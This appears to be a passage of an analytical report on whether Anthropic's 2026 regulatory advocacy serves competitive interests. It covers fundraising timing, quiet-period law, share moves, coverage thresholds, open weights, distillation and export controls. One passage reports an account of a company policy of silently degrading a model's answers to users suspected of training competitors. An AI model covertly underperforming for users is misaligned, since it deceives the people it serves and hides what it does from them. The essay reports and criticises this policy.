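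Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company believes. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, but they have little to sue over if it warns of one that never materialises, so lawyers include almost every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages (Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*) and 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The risks range from human extinction to Amodei's personal reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). We can't learn much about what the executives expect from a few sentences on advocacy in a document that long.

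The risk factors are also one-sided by design. Even if Anthropic's executives were sure that a testing law would badly hurt their rivals, they would have no reason to say so in a list of risks. An internal forecast of how such a law would change the company's market share would be much better evidence, whether it showed a gain or a loss.

The passages disclose the cost of Anthropic's advocacy, so shareholders cannot truthfully say later that the company hid it from them. The disclosure may also make the advocacy easier to continue, because people who bought the shares had fair warning.

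### How often is it "shortly before" a financing event?

Anthropic raised money so often in 2026 that the timing of its essays that year proves little. A count of its fundraising rounds going back to 2023 can show whether the same is true of its earlier calls for regulation.

Anthropic had eleven large financing events from the start of 2023 to the end of November 2026:

- **2023:** a funding round on 23 May, and investments by Amazon on 25 September and Google on 27 October
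- **2024:** further investments by Amazon on 27 March and 22 November
- **2025:** funding rounds on 3 March and 2 September, and an investment by Microsoft and Nvidia on 18 November
- **2026:** funding rounds on 12 February and 28 May, and the IPO on 19 November

These are the dates when the companies announced the deals or the press reported them. Counting overlapping days only once, 915 of the 1,430 days in the period (64%) fell within the 90 days before one of these dates. Including smaller deals could only raise this share.

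The next table applies the same test to eight of the company's calls for regulation. Besides those already described, they include Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, a 2024 company statement called *The case for targeted regulation*, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers.

| Call for regulation | Days until the next financing event |
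|---|---|
| Senate testimony, 25 July 2023 | 62 |
| *The case for targeted regulation*, 31 October 2024 | 22 |
| Amodei's essay in *The New York Times*, 5 June 2025 | 89 |
| Endorsement of SB 53, 8 September 2025 | 71 |
| Paper on a coordinated slowdown, early June 2026 | About 170 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 10 June 2026 | 162 |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September 2026 | 68 |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 30 November 2026 | None so far |

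Five of the eight came within 90 days before a financing event. If Anthropic had picked the dates at random, we would expect five.

The result depends somewhat on what counts as a financing event. Without the five investments by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, only 38% of days fall in the 90 days before a financing event, so we would expect three of the eight calls to fall there by chance. Two do, and one of them, the *New York Times* essay, is inside the window by a single day. Eight calls are too few to rule out a modest effect, and someone else might choose a different eight, but nothing here suggests that Anthropic timed its requests to its fundraising.

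OpenAI's big financing events were further apart. It took a large investment from Microsoft in January 2023, sold $300 million of shares that April, and then announced big rounds in October 2024, March 2025 and February 2026. About 30% of the days from 2023 to 2025 fell within the 90 days before one of these events, so the timing of a request could be more informative in OpenAI's case. But Altman made his best-known request, for a licensing agency, 18 days after the April 2023 share sale and more than sixteen months before the next round. The timing of his June 2026 proposal is much more suspicious, because it came on the day OpenAI announced its draft S-1, though he later put off the offering.

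None of this reduces the conflict of interest. Anthropic's base rate is high because the company is almost always about to raise money, so it nearly always has a reason to care what investors think.

### What a company may say before it sells shares

US law limits how a company can promote itself before an offering, and lawyers call a breach of these limits gun-jumping. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public until it has publicly filed its registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that stirs up investors' interest can count even if it never mentions shares. After that filing, the company may make offers in person, but written offers must meet the legal requirements for a prospectus. Companies call this whole stretch the quiet period, and by custom it lasts until 25 days after trading begins.

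A confidential draft does not count as a public filing, so between submitting its draft on 1 June and filing publicly on 26 October, Anthropic could discuss an offering with large institutional investors but not promote it to anyone else. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explained that the company also had to publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before a road show, the meetings at which executives pitch the shares to investors.

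The SEC has made exceptions so that companies can go on functioning in the meantime. Three are relevant here:

- Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice with only basic facts. Anthropic cited this rule in its notice of 1 June, which gave neither a price nor a number of shares.
- Rule 169 protects factual business information of a kind the company regularly releases to people such as customers and suppliers. It does not cover forecasts.
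- Rule 163A protects communications made more than 30 days before the public filing, provided they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading further in the last 30 days.

Amodei's policy essays do not fit Rule 169 well, because they are full of predictions and opinions. Rule 163A seems to fit better, because he published the June essay 138 days before the public filing and the September essay 44 days before it. But its condition about stopping further distribution is awkward to apply to an essay that stays online and that journalists keep quoting.

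Anthropic might not need an exception. An essay that asks Congress for a law, gives no financial information and never mentions the shares is probably not an offer, especially if its author was publishing long essays before he planned to sell shares. The counterargument is that a chief executive who describes at length how powerful his company's models are is telling investors something they want to hear. Companies have got into trouble for publicity less obviously relevant to investors. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google had to add the interview to its registration statement.

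A company can still make some public statements during the quiet period. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that business and political pressure would not set the pace of its AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). His essay of 30 November also appeared within the customary 25 days, but the company had already sold its shares by then.

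Because these rules discourage ordinary promotion, a policy essay is one of the few places where an executive preparing an offering can write at length about how important his technology is. A cynical executive would find that useful. But publishing nothing would have been legally safer, since the essays of June and September exposed Anthropic to some risk of a dispute with the SEC or a delay to its offering.

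### The share rise of 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, up 15.86% and the highest close since the IPO. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that the company's market value rose by $190 billion in a day. Amodei had published his outline for federal legislation that morning, and Nitzberg put the two events together in a headline, but the timing alone does not show that investors liked the idea of regulation.

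Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of such a rise is due to one piece of news. They look at earlier trading, usually several months of it, to see how closely the share follows the market. Then they calculate:

*abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market's movement that day*

If the abnormal return is much larger than the share's usual daily swings, and no other important news came out at the same time, the event probably caused it. To test for protection from rivals, one would also check whether the rivals' shares fell.

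Anthropic had traded for only six sessions before the essay, far too few to establish how its shares normally move. A crude alternative is to subtract the market's return from Anthropic's gain. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), which leaves about 14 percentage points unexplained. But AI shares were recovering from a sell-off. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were up almost 9% and 8% during the session, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). Subtracting their gains instead leaves roughly 7 points unexplained.

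A gain of 7 points was not unusual for this stock. It had risen about 11% in the previous session, before the essay appeared. Two days after the essay, it climbed 6.1% between the open and mid-afternoon with no company news, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Climbs 6.1% Intraday With No Company News to Explain It* (2026).

Besides the rumours about encryption, there was other news on 30 November. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned an announcement on the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In China, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the rise to unconfirmed talk of better-than-expected revenue in November. Anthropic was also due to enter an MSCI share index the next day, and funds that track an index have to buy shares in the companies in it. 정 suggested that investors had welcomed the company's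 safety measures, but also that some were looking for a bargain after the price fell below $83 the week before.

The timing of the rise within the day makes the essay look even less important. EconoTimes reported that the shares were up more than 3% in premarket trading, 14 minutes before Axios published *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). They were up roughly 7% at the open, according to Nolan, and more than doubled that gain by the close. Investors could have reacted to the essay before the market opened. Some may have needed longer to read its more than 4,000 words, but much of the later rise probably had other causes.

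Even a clean measurement of the essay's effect would not isolate the effect of regulation, because Amodei also announced in it that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quoted him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Investors might have disliked the delay and liked the proposed law, or the reverse.

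Rivals' share prices also don't show whether investors expected a law to protect Anthropic from competition. Alphabet, whose Google subsidiary makes the competing Gemini models, rose 7.35%, which would be surprising if investors expected that. But analysts at Jefferies ranked one of Alphabet's models among the best that day, and Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and neither do most of the startups that critics want to protect. The Chinese open-weight model developers Zhipu and MiniMax are exceptions, as both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

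An unexpected vote in Congress would be a much better event to study than an essay, because Amodei's views were already well known and restating them could hardly change anyone's estimate of a law's chances. If a strict testing bill unexpectedly passed a committee, and Anthropic's shares rose that day while those of open-weight developers fell, critics would have evidence that investors expected the law to protect Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares fell too, that would suggest investors were more worried about the law's cost to the company.

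## Whom the companies' proposed rules would cover

Whether a rule would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic depends first on which companies have to obey it. Most of the 2026 proposals set a coverage threshold, a level of computation, revenue or spending above which the rule applies to a developer. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. The two relevant levels are 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

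### Anthropic's framework

On 10 June, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations written mainly for Congress. A law based on it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The rules would cover a laboratory with no customers if it spent enough, so the spending condition closes much of the gap that an exemption based on revenue alone would leave. A company that trains only small models would be exempt even if its revenue were large.

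A developer above the threshold would have to:

- test its models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and publish a summary of the results;
- publish a safety framework, certify every year that it complies, and report on its overall risks every six months;
- engage, within six months of the law's passage, at least one independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and unredacted reports, who then publishes a review;
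- protect its models from theft by outsiders and its own staff, and test those defences regularly;
- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. Tying fines to revenue would be an odd choice for a company trying to burden smaller rivals. If fines were proportional to revenue, Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue pace, would pay more than a hundred times as much for the same offence as a company earning $500 million.

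The framework is less definite about blocking releases, offering "possible approaches" rather than a recommendation. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time and access, or if an evaluation found that its models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own risk assessment.

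Most of the listed violations are failures of reporting or evaluation, and the last concerns models already on the market, so Sacks's picture of models queueing for approval does not describe this arrangement well. It better describes the essay, in which Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his template and wants unsafe models "blocked or reversed".

Anthropic wants Congress to preempt state laws only if it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Even then, Anthropic wants federal law to displace state law only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing, and companies that obeyed the federal rules would get no immunity from lawsuits under state law. A company seeking corrosive capture would want nearly the opposite.

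### OpenAI's proposal and the House draft

A week earlier, on 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had set out a plan it called "reverse federalism". Congress would turn the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Large developers would also have to pay for an outside audit every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before their release.

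OpenAI's plan includes the queue that Sacks complained about, since developers would wait for CAISI to review a model before releasing it. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI gave no figure for its threshold. It wanted rules that reduced risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", a direct response to the regulatory-capture charge. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) called this protection against lock-in "asserted rather than engineered". She wrote that the audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a startup moving into the frontier tier, and that their effect would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid.

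Khan also pointed out that the companies would have influence whatever the threshold, because CAISI would develop its tests with them and rely partly on measurements they supplied. In her words, "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Most critics argue about exemptions and seem to consider the tests too small a detail, but the tests could matter for longer, since an agency can revise them without a vote in Congress.

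Two days after OpenAI's proposal, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its binding requirements would apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. States could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not regulate how companies build it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions largely matched those in the state laws and that it included fines of up to $1 million a day. The consultancy FGS Global reported that, by late June, neither chamber's leadership had backed the draft.

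Both OpenAI's plan and the House draft would preempt state laws, and Khan worried that this would happen before replacements were ready. Congress can preempt a state law on the day it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace it. In the meantime, developers would face fewer obligations than they do now, which would benefit every large developer, including Anthropic, whatever their intentions.

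### Five rules side by side

Most of the wording in these proposals comes from California legislation. SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic endorsed, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the thresholds and duties of SB 1047.

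| Proposal | Threshold | Main duties | Covers | Exempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | Risk tests, independent evaluators, six-monthly reports, security; possible power to block releases | Large developers, even those with little revenue | Developers that fall short on computation or on both financial conditions |
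| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | No figure | Yearly audits; CAISI evaluation before release, without power to block | Large frontier developers and the most capable models | Startups and researchers, as an aim |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Revenue over $500 million; model definition close to the state laws' | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | The largest developers | Developers with lower revenue, from most duties |
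| SB 53, in force | Over 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | All developers above 10^26 FLOP, in two tiers | Developers below 10^26 FLOP |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost; for fine-tuned models, 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Ability to shut models down, incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of any revenue; operators of computing clusters | Developers of cheaper models |

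Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exempting small developers to answer the regulatory-capture charge leaves a rule open to this criticism, and fully meeting Newsom's objection would require covering them.

Anthropic's framework is also broader than SB 53. Its computation threshold is ten times lower, and its spending condition covers companies that SB 53 would leave in the lighter tier. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, about six times as many models exceed the lower threshold, though some of their developers might not meet either financial condition.

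### Amodei's answer, checked against the statute

In his August reply to Baker and Sacks, Amodei listed exemptions and also argued that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it, much as formal courts protect vulnerable people better than "mob justice" does. He wrote that AI would concentrate power even without regulation, because training and running the best models takes so much computation. He added that the testing Anthropic had urged on CAISI and the White House would be stricter for frontier models than for models behind the frontier, which he said "differentially advantages challengers".

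The point about computation is a reasonable reply to anyone who assumes that an unregulated market would stay open. But it doesn't settle what effect the rules would have, since they could make an already concentrated market more concentrated.

He also made a claim that anyone can check. SB 53 and SB 1047, he wrote, "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs", with the line at $500 million for SB 53. The text of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not bear this out. It defines a "frontier developer" by computation alone and a "large frontier developer" by computation and revenue together. A developer above 10^26 FLOP that earns less than $500 million is still a frontier developer, and it has to:

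- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from silencing or punishing employees who report such risks.

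Amodei was wrong to say "completely," because the exemption is complete only for developers below 10^26 FLOP. He was roughly right about the burden, though, since the remaining duties are light. Much of the required report would fit on an ordinary product page, and only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer could still be sued by an employee it had punished.

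The lighter tier may even have included no companies, based on public estimates. The three models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and two versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and CSIS expected both companies to exceed the revenue threshold easily.

Amodei describes SB 1047 less precisely. The bill had no revenue threshold and would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers. He did say that Anthropic was ambivalent about the bill and had objected to its lower threshold.

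Changes to the revenue threshold in SB 53 helped mid-sized companies. Legislators first added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, which the committee described as concessions to the bill's opponents. If the purpose had been to cover as many of the leaders' competitors as possible, legislators would have kept the threshold at $100 million.

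Amodei's claim about stricter tests for the leaders does not apply to most of Anthropic's own framework. A developer would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when a new model was materially more capable than the developer's own earlier models. A company a year behind Anthropic would therefore produce the same kinds of documents and engage the same kinds of evaluators. Its only advantage would be that a government would have less reason to use its power to block releases against a weaker model.

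### A challenger with billions to spend

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, defended the $500 million revenue threshold in an interview with WIRED in July. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," he said. The reporter, Maxwell Zeff, answered that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so the startups that might one day compete with Anthropic are the ones likely to reach such thresholds. He named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which had each raised billions but earned far less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

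This objection is stronger than the usual one about startups in general. A company can't become a rival to Anthropic on $20 million, so exempting companies that small does not put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

The three startups would fare differently under the two sets of rules. SB 53 separates its tiers by revenue alone, so a company with billions in the bank but little revenue would stay in the lighter tier even after training a model above 10^26 FLOP. Under Anthropic's framework, the same company would have to meet every requirement once it trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion a year on research. In August, Amodei cited SB 53 and SB 1047 as evidence that Anthropic's proposals spare challengers. He did not mention Anthropic's own framework, published two months earlier, which would spare fewer of them.

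There is a good safety reason for the difference, since a dangerous model is no safer before its developer starts selling it. Zeff thought Anthropic should drop the claim about startups and argue that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same. Making that argument would be more honest about who would bear the burden, but Anthropic would give up part of its defence against the capture charge. It would be conceding that the rule would bind serious competitors and justifying this by the benefit to the public.

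The proposed rules would add less work for some challengers because they already face similar duties in Europe. The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, including evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that sells such a model in Europe, as the French company Mistral would, has to do much of this work whatever Congress decides.

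### Compliance costs beside a training budget

How much a "tollbooth" matters depends on how much it costs. Khan notes that the House draft implies an annual budget of about $100 million for CAISI, and she counts roughly five frontier developers. If CAISI spent the whole budget on evaluating them, the federal figure would be roughly $20 million per developer per year.

This figure is only a stand-in for what a company would spend. It includes money CAISI would spend on other work, and it leaves out what companies would spend to write reports, pay auditors and improve their security. The table compares it with several budgets.

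| Budget | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|
| One training run at SB 1047's $100 million line | 20% |
| Yearly revenue of $500 million | 4% |
| Yearly research spending of $1 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace, about $67 billion | 0.03% |

Relative to revenue, the rules would cost a company at the $500 million line more than a hundred times as much as they would cost Anthropic. This supports the first claim in the regulatory-capture charge, at least for companies just above the line. But a cost of 2% of the research budget is unlikely to stop a company that can raise a billion dollars a year. If the true cost were five times as high, it would take 10% of that budget, which would hurt the company but wouldn't clearly stop it.

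The main constraint may be hiring rather than money, though. Khan thinks CAISI would struggle most to hire experts, because running evaluations takes much less computation than training does and AI companies can pay experts far more. Startups would compete for the same few people against employers with far larger budgets.

Delay could be even worse for a startup. One that spends $1 billion a year would spend $250 million during a three-month hold, and if it has only one model, it would have nothing new to sell in that time. Anthropic would lose more money from the same hold but could rely on revenue from its existing products. A delay that protects challengers while they are behind could therefore endanger them once they catch up. OpenAI's rule that a developer may release its model if CAISI is late would limit this harm, but it would also allow the release of models that nobody had finished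 testing.

A flat fine also takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The House draft sets a maximum of $1 million a day, so a year of violations could cost $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and about 0.5% for Anthropic. Fines that scale with revenue, as Anthropic proposes, would remove this difference.

### How computation thresholds go wrong

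Legislators like computation thresholds because a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply. But in December Anthropic published evidence that computation is a poor proxy for what a model can do.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, released data on the training of its models. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that people tend to overestimate the figure (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He also clarified that it includes the later stages of training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026), which is important because SB 53 counts those stages.

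Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic does not have to publish the law's transparency report for them, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving them. The company is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the Mythos and Fable models could well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

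This is awkward for Anthropic, which has cited its support for SB 53 as evidence that it accepts burdens on itself. Judging by Epoch AI's list in May, the law would have covered xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Two facts count against the idea that Anthropic planned this. When it endorsed the bill in September 2025, it warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. And its June framework would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which should cover many of its own models, though given Kaplan's "considerably less", some could still fall below it.

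A fixed computation threshold can end up covering too few models or too many. As training methods improve, a developer needs less computation to reach the same ability. Nesov guessed that new methods in 2026 had cut the requirement to about a third. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and its developer would fall outside every rule in the table that sets a computation threshold. But chips also get cheaper and training runs get larger, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

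Raising the threshold would keep small companies out but let more dangerous models through. Financial conditions are better at keeping small companies out, because a startup that benefits from cheap chips stays exempt until it has a lot of money. But they don't cover a dangerous model that a small company builds cheaply. Newsom raised this concern in 2024, and Kaplan's figures make it look more realistic.

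Another approach defines coverage by what a model can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July, would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, though the agency could not forbid the release. Developers could not avoid such a law by keeping their training just under a threshold. But a startup might not know whether it was covered until it had finished training, and a small budget would not by itself exempt it.

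Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later. If Congress adopted one without keeping the financial conditions, much of the exemption that Amodei relies on in his argument with Sacks would disappear. The definitions in SB 53 could also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, but only the legislature can do so.

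### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

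The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". FGS Global reported on 26 June that the models were still offline, although talks had moved on to a common method for assessing jailbreaks. Kahn later described the restriction as temporary.

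In the same statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position is consistent with the framework Anthropic had published two days earlier, though WIRED called it "a bit ironic". On Anthropic's account of the facts, none of the violations listed in the framework seems to apply. The framework's suggested limits, published before the order arrived, would also have stopped an agency from acting on its own view of the risk or treating equally capable models differently.

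The order took Anthropic's best products off the market for at least two weeks and left its rivals free to sell theirs, which counts against the assumption that state control over releases would naturally favour Anthropic. It doesn't refute the regulatory-capture charge, because a company can want a power that it helps to design and still dislike one that it had no part in designing. The order did not result from Anthropic's lobbying, since the government relied on export-control powers it already had. Coverage thresholds and exemptions had no bearing on which company the government chose.

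## Open models, distillation and agreements to slow down

A startup that is exempt from a law because it falls far below every coverage threshold can still be harmed if the law discourages other companies from publishing the models it builds on, or stops it from learning from a stronger model. A general slowdown can also harm a well-funded challenger by keeping it from catching up with the leaders. Some of Anthropic's proposals could have these effects, so the regulatory-capture charge is more plausible for them than for audits and safety reports.

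### Weights that nobody can call back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models' weights private, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them and cannot recall the copies. Several duties that are routine for a closed developer are therefore difficult or meaningless for an open one.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
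|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Restricts access and tests its defences | Has nothing left to protect after release |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Switches it off | Can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working |
| Monitor use | Checks requests and closes abusive accounts | Cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Changes it for every user at once | Can publish a new version, but users may keep the old one or remove its safeguards |
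| Test before release | Tests the model it will sell | Can test too, but must also guess what others will turn the model into |

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Fable 5, the company complied by switching the model off. If Fable 5 had been an open model, no one could have carried out the order.

Legislators can write a shutdown requirement that open-weight developers are able to meet. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. The requirement therefore didn't cover copies outside their control, which were the most likely to cause harm.

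The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), an unsigned commentary on Amodei's June essay, singled out the combination of securing weights and compulsory outside testing. It argued that a large company can absorb the cost while an open-weight publisher mostly can't, and that Amodei never discussed this. The cost problem applies to any small developer, but open-weight publishers would also be unable to meet some of these duties with any amount of money.

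The critics also argue more broadly that open models make AI safer as well as cheaper. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft organised a letter that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the signers argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". OpenAI's signature is evidence against the view that the leading companies are united against open models.

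Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, made a similar argument about research. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so most scientists can work at the frontier only by joining one of a few companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that more researchers should therefore be able to study it. His argument is convincing about finding flaws but less so about fixing them, because attackers can keep using the old version of an open model after defenders install the corrected one.

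So the two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous the models are. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it matters a great deal that published weights can't be withdrawn, and a rule that in practice forbids publishing them might be worth the loss of competition. If the model couldn't, the rule would remove a free competitor without making anyone safer.

Anthropic did not sign Microsoft's letter. Three days later, it replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The main duties in the framework it had published in June do not include such a ban. But a developer can't honestly promise to secure weights that it intends to give away, so a strict duty to secure them would in effect ban open-weights models above the threshold.

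In his August post on X, Amodei wrote that the right rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He supported testing them as they approach the frontier. He also doubted that open weights spread power as widely as their supporters hope, because the people with the most chips can do the most with a free model.

How much room his approach would leave for open models depends on whether the threshold for restricting them rises as the best models improve. If regulators barred the release of any model that could break into well-defended networks unless its developer could monitor users and cut them off, closed developers could comply but open-weight developers couldn't, even in five years, when closed models might be far more capable. If regulators instead restricted open release only for models less than six months behind the best, open developers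 could eventually publish any model. The dangerous ability would then become openly available after six months, which is acceptable only if defenders use that time well.

Amodei's remark about testing models near the frontier suggests a threshold that rises as the frontier advances. His later proposal to block models whose security has not kept up with their abilities suggests a fixed threshold, from which Anthropic would profit more, because a free model of similar quality limits what it can charge.

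### Distillation and chips

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a company get some of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the research behind it. In its July reply, Anthropic called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Anthropic's models are among those most worth copying, so it would gain directly if the practice stopped.

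The security argument against distillation is that it helps companies in authoritarian countries keep up. Amodei fears that the governments of such countries will build more powerful models than the United States has. A distilled copy may also lack the original's safeguards.

This argument doesn't fit everything Anthropic has done. Konwinski described a policy under which the company could silently degrade its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. By his account, the policy was triggered by what users were building, not by which government they might be helping. Perhaps Anthropic thought it could not tell a front for a foreign company from an ordinary startup. Still, the policy is better evidence of a commercial motive than the timing of any essay, because it targeted users for building competing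 systems.

A narrow crackdown on distillation would punish companies that use false accounts or break a supplier's terms on a large scale, but a startup could still distil from open models or with permission. A broad law against the technique itself would close one of the cheapest routes into the market. The companies behind Microsoft's letter were worried about the broad version, so they called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

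Limits on chip exports to China also affect companies according to nationality rather than size. In his November essay, Amodei backs three bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) identifies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Tighter controls would hurt Chinese developers, while American developers would face weaker competition from China and might find chips easier to buy. But American startups that build on Chinese open-weight models could lose, since those models would probably improve more slowly.

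Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would lose sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open models, so the two best-known people in this dispute both have money at stake.

Amodei's security case for export controls is tied to his wish to slow down. He wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they slowed down for a year and Chinese companies didn't, they could lose their whole lead. The controls are supposed to prevent this by slowing China as well. The commercial and security arguments both support the controls, so Anthropic's support for them is almost no evidence of which argument persuaded the company.

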